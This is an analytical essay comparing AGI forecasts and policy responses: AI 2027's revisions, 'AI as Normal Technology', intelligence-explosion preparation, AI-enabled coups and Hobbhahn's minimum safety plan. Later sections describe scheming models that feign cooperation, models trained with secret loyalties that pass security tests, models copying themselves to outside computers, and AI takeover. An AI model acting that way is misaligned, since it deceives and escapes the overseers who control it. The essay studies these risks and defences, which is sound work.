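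Sacks's tone hardened that autumn. StationLM's *Replay 2025*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he thought people were reconsidering the idea of imminent AGI and that he cited Karpathy. Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) reports that in November he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it for turning the public against AI. But there is little evidence that the later forecasts changed American policy. The White House had published its AI Action Plan, which left the race to private companies, in July, before Sacks's statement and Kokotajlo's August revision. The revisions seem to have given officials another argument for a course they had already chosen. By June 2026 Fortune was calling Sacks the former AI czar.

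Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that such scenarios were practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because talk of imminent AGI helps them raise money. He said that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade, and he wanted governments to reconsider policies that had assumed it would. But Kokotajlo's median forecast was around 2030, which meant he gave AGI this decade roughly even odds, so a government that had prepared for those odds had no obvious reason to stop.

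Critics of the title *AI 2027* had feared this kind of response. The position behind the paper, then and since, is that AGI might come soon and that people should prepare, although nobody can confidently predict the year. This is reasonable but hard to convey in a headline, and anyone who names a year to get attention risks being publicly wrong about it.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow development, the forecast dates could pass without AGI, and many people would probably count that as another failed prediction.

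### Planning for a range of dates

Forecasts that move by several years in 18 months are a poor basis for a plan that works only if AGI arrives in a particular year. The forecasters' uncertainty was also much wider than their revisions. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. On his forecast, a research programme that needed until 2032 to produce results would probably be too late, and a charity that spent all its money by the end of 2029 would have about a 50% chance of running out too early.

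In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) turns this into a two-part test. A plan is bad if it requires more time than 2027 allows, or if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks much of November's alarm came from people catching up with evidence the companies had published months earlier.

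He has seen no plan that passes the first part by making superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027. The main practical effect of the shorter forecasts was that by November several of the people who had brought their dates forward were asking for delay. Concentrating on preparing for AGI had been reasonable when it was expected around 2030. Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause, or at least substantially slow down, and for an international agreement to follow. They argued that companies were not on course to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and also wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

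## AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually and under human direction. They think the rest of the world would still have decades to adjust after AI took over AI research, whereas the forecasters who called for a pause in November 2026 feared that little time would remain.

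In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor describe present-day AI as a tool that people control. They predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and that its largest economic effects will take decades. They therefore recommend treating it as a tool, which they think requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. They present this as their median outcome, without attaching probabilities, and don't cover military AI.

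*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a newsletter follow-up to the original essay, adds that the essay's economic and safety arguments hardly overlap. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the obstacles to adopting AI, and the safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

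### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor start from diffusion theory, which studies how technologies spread. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion. They later split diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organisations and societies. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage.

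| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Compute, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Making products reliable, and capturing knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn a tool and change habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, regulations and laws |

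"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by simply switching to electric power. Productivity rose once they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

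Innovation can also be slow when developers need real-world data to improve a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data. The process took over two decades because each round put cars on roads where mistakes could kill people.

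Hospitals have learned to be careful with AI because tools that do well in testing can fail in use. Epic, a medical-records company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as criminal risk, and found that most relied on statistical methods that are decades old.

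### Why test scores say little about usefulness

GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the exam mostly tests knowledge of law, which language models are good at retrieving, and hardly tests the work of a lawyer. It is easy to check whether a model has sorted legal requests into the right categories. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but filings are harder to evaluate because they have no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easiest tasks to measure are the least like professional work.

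Forecasts have the same problem. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Accuracy scores also don't show how reliable a system is. Suppose two AI agents each succeed 70% of the time on 100 kinds of task. The first always succeeds at the same 70, so a company can assign it those and have people do the rest. The second fails at random, so somebody has to check all its work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent. To assess reliability, the team measured whether agents were consistent, handled small changes, and recognized their own errors, and whether their failures were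 recoverable. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

He concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks and running without supervision. This finding supports the economic argument better than the history of electricity does, because it comes from the systems that companies are now trying to use. It is also the part of the argument that a better model could most directly overturn.

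### Intelligence, power and supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption behind most fears about superintelligence, that a sufficiently intelligent system will achieve its goals. They think the property that matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, with almost the same brains, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI acting alone with people using AI. They predict that in most fields AI alone won't be much better.

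Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation. In other areas, they argue, skilled people are already close to the limit that chance allows. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached a maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had not meant a biological limit, since training, better polls and AI itself can all improve human forecasters.

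That answer makes the prediction harder to test, because if the human team may use the best AI, AI alone can win only when the people make the result worse. A fair test would have to limit the team to the "simple automated tools" that the original essay mentions, or measure how much the humans add, which the essay acknowledges is almost nothing in chess.

If AI stays a tool, more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising it. Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. His example is software engineering, which he divides into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining a product that someone is accountable for. He estimates that coding was only about a third of the work. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would finish 1.5 times as fast, far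 short of a tenfold speedup.

Requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes would waste most of the benefit of using it. Narayanan and Kapoor list other ways to supervise AI, drawn from engineering and computer security: audits, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, because badly controlled AI will make too many expensive mistakes. Their own account of social media gives a reason to doubt this. They say that social media companies neglected safety and regulators were slow, partly because nobody could clearly trace the harm to a product.

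### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly prefer it to nonproliferation, which they say includes licensing developers and banning the release of model weights.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal passwords, to illustrate the choice between training models to refuse harmful requests and placing defences elsewhere. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a thief, and the model lacks the context to distinguish them, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, the essay would likewise put the main defences at the point where people buy materials and equipment.

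Nonproliferation has its own dangers. Many people know how to build models and training is getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. With only a few models in use, one flaw would affect everyone, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. If the weights leaked, a country that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences.

| Policy | Their position | Main reason |
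|---|---|---|
| A national race to AGI | Against | No single capability unlocks AI's economic benefits |
| Central control by one regulator or a few developers | Against | It concentrates power and creates single points of failure |
| Licences to build models, or bans on open weights | Against | They are hard to enforce and keep tools from defenders |
| Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection | For | They help whichever view of AI is right |
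| Open models and competition | For, cautiously | They spread defences, but could make a superintelligence harder to control |

These positions conflict with most of the plans that short timelines inspired. Aschenbrenner wants to merge the laboratories, and nonproliferation is one of the three parts of Hendrycks and his co-authors' strategy. In response to both kinds of race, Narayanan argues that the economic potential already exists and that a country realises it by using AI well. He draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technologies and that these differences strongly affect their power.

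A year later, the authors had become somewhat more open to intervention. Their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), treats export controls on chips as a modest step over which reasonable people can differ, although the original essay had listed them under nonproliferation. It also accepts that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They reserve "extraordinary" for measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who did not cause them, or bypass normal lawmaking. They regret one precedent, the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking.

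Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends heavily on how they treat the risk of losing control of AI. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of uncertainty in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before better measurements settled the matter. Alexander disputes that putting a risk in this category justifies giving it low priority. He has a point, because if a defence takes ten years to build and the decisive measurement will come in nine, waiting for the measurement is a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, but they reject weighing the options by probability because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate one.

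### Laboratories that adopt their own tools at once

Slow diffusion offers little protection if the first important use of AI is AI research. An AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt its models, because the people who build a model are also its first users. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests this is already happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to superintelligence are mostly outside the laboratory, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. In his keynote, Narayanan distinguishes four things that people tend to treat as one: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He says a company could build self-improving AI within a year, and none of the others would automatically follow. New medicines would still need clinical trials with thousands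 of patients, which often take 10 to 15 years. Self-improvement might also be little more than an automated search through small changes to a model, which researchers have done for years.

The example of medicine is a good answer to anyone who expects a cure for cancer soon after research is automated. It is a weaker answer to the fears behind the other plans in this debate. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks worry about weapons, cyberattacks and a state that suddenly overtakes its rivals, and an army under threat would not spend ten years on trials. The essay excludes military AI, so it barely addresses these fears. A government could accept all its claims about offices and hospitals and still have a reason to race.

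Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded in 2025 that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. Narayanan's keynote defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. Their 2025 guide nevertheless advises focusing on how people deploy AI, even if it learns to improve itself.

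### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Alexander's first objection to the essay is to the idea that advanced AI, once it exists, would spread slowly. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory it was installed in, an AI system might be able to help a company adopt it by writing the software that connects it to the company's databases, interviewing staff about unwritten procedures and training them to use it. If it were good enough, a firm could employ it much as it employs a remote worker, without reorganising.

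Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

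These figures mostly concern models much weaker than today's. They also can't show how quickly organizations would adopt AI that needed no new workflow. But better AI would not by itself change a hospital's liability or lead a legislature to amend its licensing rules. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known. AI seems likely to speed up its own adoption a good deal in software companies and new firms, but much less where law or public trust limits how fast it can be adopted.

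### How much "normal" can cover

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. A system that could make those decisions would have to think much as people do, and the post questions whether such a system would be normal. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell admires the label but expects it to cause "constructive misinterpretation". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

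Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title but would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception. They also call their thesis almost tautological to anyone who shares their view of how technology affects society. This helps defend the thesis but also weakens it. If AI could come to do most cognitive work and still count as normal, calling it normal tells us little about its capability, and the thesis is mainly about speed and control. It could be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, AI might take 30 years to spread and still end up running institutions that nobody could take back from it.

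### Harms that arrive before adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a criminal with a capable model doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They note that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became standard equipment for defenders, who know their own systems better than intruders do.

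Recent tests make this comparison less comforting. Older tools for finding flaws needed a skilled person to turn what they found into an attack on a whole network. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access, so it doesn't show that they could do the same to a well-guarded bank.

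The two halves of the essay are also in tension. If organisations take years to adopt AI, hospitals and schools will take years to adopt AI defences too, while attackers can use a new model the day they get it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect openly available models to follow the best closed ones within months. They recognise that hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended, and that the US government has been poor at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. They conclude that restricting access can at best delay attackers by a few months, and that governments should use that time to improve defences. Those months could still be valuable, so restricting access and building defences look more complementary than the essay suggests.

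### Common ground with the *AI 2027* team

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together after attending a workshop with members of both groups. The participants had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

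The central concept in the statement is "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both sides agree that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. This gives their thesis a clear test, which the word "normal" alone does not provide. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, because they think it can't be developed in a laboratory alone and would need slow feedback from the real world.

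Both sides thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. They disagreed about what such benchmark results would show. Lifland and his colleagues regard tests of research engineering as important evidence about the automation of AI research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

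They found it easier to agree on policy. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and no autonomous AI control of critical systems. They all consider alignment unsolved and would not rely on it as the only defence. They also all think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though some doubt that one will happen.

Part of the agreement may no longer hold. The statement says that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, which Kokotajlo's side accepted "only barely". A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought it might well arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor had not made the same shift, so the two groups now disagree about the next two years as well as the longer term.

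### Jobs, revenue and proofs in 2026

The essay's main adoption figure comes from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The same researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in each hour they used AI. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%. Better tools would raise productivity more for the same hours of use. In November 2026, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel still found AI adoption so ordinary as to be boring (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

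Revenue suggests faster change. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that AI companies' revenue growth should outweigh any number of anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI products. OpenAI's 2025 revenue exceeded what *AI 2027* predicted. Revenue is better evidence than user counts, since few companies keep paying for a tool nobody uses. But factories bought electric motors for decades before their productivity rose, so spending can rise well before the changes the essay says will take longest.

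Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view on jobs in the spring of 2026. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. Narayanan adds that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that they would nearly disappear. When he and Kapoor looked into layoffs of software engineers that companies had blamed on AI, they found that every company was under financial pressure.

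Layoffs may be the wrong measure of AI's effect on employment. In November, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The shortfall came from reduced hiring. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The study lists AI as a possible cause, but the decline began only weeks after the release of GPT-4, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. The figures weaken the claim that AI has barely affected employment, but they don't contradict the essay's longer-term forecast that people will move into new kinds of work, which allows for large losses in particular occupations.

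In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, with a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as noting that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

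Narayanan can fairly point out that a computer checked every step, and that he had always expected AI to do best where checking is easy. But he had also called creativity the epitome of a task that nobody can verify, and the proof suggests that training on checkable problems can produce something that at least functions like creativity. The proof doesn't affect his claims about hospitals, offices and laws, or his predictions about forecasting and persuasion. It poses a bigger challenge to the joint statement's forecast that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029, though whether the AI worked "independently" is debatable because Alpöge took part in the proof.

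Narayanan's team is running an experiment closer to the point in dispute. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have solved but whose solution is not yet published. Those researchers then judge the agents' work. The problems are fairly open-ended, so an agent has to choose a direction without a program to check whether the choice was right.

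## Preparing for an intelligence explosion that may be close

If AI agents learned to choose research directions well, one of the last obstacles to automated AI research would be gone, and there might be little time left to prepare. Two proposals from early 2025 cover what to do before then. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), both of Forethought, ask what society should prepare for besides misaligned AI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asks what an AI company should do at minimum if it expects AGI in two or three years.

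### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they use the trends of early 2025, when the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year and the compute available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many equally able AI researchers each year, a growth rate 600 times the human one. This growth matters little while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate. They thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades, and quite possibly within a few years.

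Extra research brings less than proportional progress, so they use a formula from growth economics:

*g* = α*S*^λ*A*^(−β)

Here *g* is the rate of technological progress, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. Setting λ at 0.75 allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and setting β at 2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because researchers use up the easier ideas ten times as fast. Over ten years that comes to

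21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the compute for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold.

| | Growth in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Human researchers alone, at 4% a year | 1.5 times |
| Needed for a century of progress | About 620 times |
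| Needed after allowing for physical bottlenecks | About 10,000 times |
| Conservative scenario | About 10 million times |
| Aggressive scenario, with a feedback loop | About 100 trillion times |

The formula gives more than 300 years of progress at today's pace in the conservative scenario. So someone who thinks *r* is below 1, and so expects no software intelligence explosion, could still expect a century of progress in a decade. That decade starts soon after AI matches human researchers, perhaps a few years later.

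### How much experiments would slow it down

A lot of research requires more than thinking. Chemists need laboratories, and drug trials need patients and time. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a requirement of roughly 1,000-fold growth in research effort, somewhat above the formula's 620, and multiply it by ten to be cautious. Growth in their conservative scenario is a thousand times more than this 10,000-fold requirement. They also give a version of the formula that splits research into cognitive effort, with a weight of 0.7, and physical labour and equipment, with a weight of 0.3. If the physical part didn't grow at all, the initial jump in cognitive effort would have to be about 3.7 times as large, and its growth rate afterwards about 43% higher.

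But the result depends heavily on this version of the formula letting thought replace experiments without limit. Davidson's critics borrowed a figure from manufacturing (a ρ of −0.4) that makes substitution harder. With that figure and the same weights, infinitely many AI researchers would raise total research input only about 20-fold, just short of the 21.5-fold jump needed at the start. A century of progress in a decade would then be impossible unless laboratories and equipment multiplied too.

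MacAskill and Moorhouse concede something similar in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The economist Phil Trammell suggested a model in which researchers do the easily divided tasks first, so each extra researcher helps less. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. The average over the decade is about seven times, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case is then no longer clear.

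MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, need few experiments, and simulations could replace many of the experiments in others. Abundant AI labour would also make it worthwhile to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best possible experiments, and companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and eventually robots to staff them. The proofs of 2026 support their claim about mathematics. But a hundred years of progress in mathematics and software would change the world quite differently from the last hundred years, which also brought antibiotics and jet aircraft. Several of the dangers that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse most are weapons, which also require physical construction and testing.

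### The grand challenges

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the problem by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology, so it would be as if everybody were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

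In such a decade, people would have to make decisions about developments that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "grand challenges". A development counts as one if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Misaligned AI takes over, or people gradually hand it the running of governments and economies |
| Destructive technology | Engineered pathogens, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals |
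| Concentrated power | Coups, AI that keeps a regime loyal to its founder's values, a race to claim resources in space |
| Digital minds | Whether AI systems can suffer, and whether they should have wages or votes |
| Public reasoning | AI that argues persuasively for falsehoods, or people so suspicious of AI that they ignore good advice |
| Opportunities to miss | Widely shared wealth, better forecasts, agreements that AI helps to verify |

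Addressing some of the challenges of an intelligence explosion makes others harder. Giving AI systems legal rights might reduce their incentive to deceive people, since they could pursue their goals openly, but it would also give a misaligned system more power to start with. If each copy of an AI could vote, the system that copied itself fastest would win elections.

The 0.1% threshold is low, and the list doesn't rank its entries. Someone with a limited budget and perhaps two years would see from it that there is a lot to do, but wouldn't know what to do first.

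### AI-enabled coups

Seizures of power are the challenge that Forethought has worked out in most detail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to fire and civil servants have to administer, and either can refuse. AI could remove this check in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
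- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI project trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking or weapons design until they are strong enough to act.

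Davidson and colleagues think a coup is most likely to come from leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes three routes to a coup: subverting an existing military, building a new armed force, or winning an election and then using AI to dismantle the checks on the winner's power.

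The systems they have in mind are better than the best human experts at the skills needed for seizing power. By the end of 2026, AI had come closest to that level in hacking, but models that can break into a simulated company network are still a long way from being able to run an army. An elected leader who wanted to weaken courts or watch opponents could start with much less capable AI, so the third route will probably become possible first.

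As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon's decision to contract with four competing laboratories in 2025 was consistent with the last recommendation, but its blacklisting of Anthropic in 2026 left the military with one fewer supplier.

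Sharing the best systems also conflicts with keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Giving access to courts, legislators and rival companies, but not to the public, would reduce the conflict. But whoever decided who gets access would hold a powerful position.

### What can wait for aligned superintelligence

A sceptic can accept the whole list and still argue that only alignment is worth working on now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make plans for space law worthless, while people can ask an aligned one to draft better space law than anyone could write today.

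MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is sometimes right to leave a problem for future AI to solve. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a chemist who spends the next three years screening compounds by hand will help patients in the meantime but add little afterwards. However, they argue that waiting is a mistake in several kinds of cases.

Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. A group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later, so no one else could use it to restore the old constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, since it's easier for AI to help people who already have power than to take power itself when it starts with none.

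Other problems will arise late, but the chance to deal with them comes early. States are negotiating norms for autonomous weapons now. They will probably make major new agreements about outer space by about 2027, and the last big one has lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties and new institutions take years to set up, however good the advice is. Replacing a company chief or a president also takes years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may already be in office when it starts. Institutions keep to their schedules even in an emergency. In 2020, American regulators held the key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

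Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will develop superintelligence first. A state might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, so the United States and China could both gain by agreeing to share. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would have no reason to sign. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but the winner would also have little reason to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might one day enforce treaties, for example by controlling automated armies that can't break them, but that technology may not exist until the race is nearly over.

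Early work can also let people get useful help from AI sooner. If procurement rules or privacy worries keep officials from using the best models, they will make decisions without superintelligent advice. Removing those obstacles now could bring them that advice a few months earlier, which would be valuable if AI were doing years of work in that time. In some cases, the best preparation is to postpone the problem. States could agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System for now, and set the rules for settling other stars once they have better advice.

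### What they propose, and two objections

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want data centres and chip production to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to be able to use frontier AI. They want competent and accountable people in the positions that will matter most. They think developers should start building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice, so that people already know and trust them when decisions have to be made quickly. They think lawyers and officials should begin designing institutions for digital minds and for property in space. They also want more people to understand the intelligence explosion in advance, so that decision-makers will need less time to catch up.

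People who think misaligned AI will very probably take over object that preparing for other problems is a distraction. If they are right about the odds, those preparations are worth much less. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10% expects them to matter in nine futures out of ten, while someone who puts it at 90% expects them to matter in only one. Even then, it doesn't follow that all the effort should go into alignment, because an effective measure against coups that takes little effort could still be worth more than the thousandth researcher on a crowded alignment problem. The objection is stronger if nobody can align superintelligence in time, because then the only way to avoid a takeover is not to build it, and most of the preparations are for a world that governments should be trying to prevent.

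Another worry is that early work will be wasted, because AI might soon do it better or because the explosion might come decades later or never. This risk is greater for some proposals than for others. A law requiring audits for hidden loyalties would still be useful if AGI came in 2045, as would officials who understand AI, but a negotiating tool built around the models of 2026 would be obsolete within a year or two. Given how far forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026, preparations that stay useful seem the better choice, unless a short-lived one needs few resources or would matter enormously in 2027.

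### Hobbhahn's minimum plan

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Hobbhahn starts by imagining that an AI company tells him it expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays the work by no more than three months. He wants to have a good answer ready.

His median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027 and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably in 2026, which was nearly right if 80% time horizons are now about a working day. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which draws on workshops with about 50 people, planned for the same date and also listed conditions for humanity's survival that nobody had yet met.

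Hobbhahn thinks the default outcome is catastrophic unless companies achieve at least two things, the first of which is security. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, a company should protect its model weights at level four of the five in a RAND report, enough to resist most operations by the most capable states. Otherwise a thief could steal the model and ignore all the safety work, or the model could copy itself to outside computers. The company also has to protect its algorithms and stop intruders from retraining the model on the company's computers.

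The second is that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must not be scheming successfully. A scheming model pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own goals. For Hobbhahn, it is enough that developers can detect the model's schemes or stop them from succeeding, even if they can't prove that it is aligned.

He assumes that safety researchers will make no breakthroughs before then, that governments will pass no major new laws, and that nobody will stop racing. To meet the second condition, he wants companies to keep building models that reason in readable language that accurately reflects why they act, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use or makes high-stakes use five times as expensive. He also wants them to study how scheming develops, for instance by searching 100 million real responses for signs of it. Meanwhile, they should watch their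 models closely and limit the harm that a scheming one could do.

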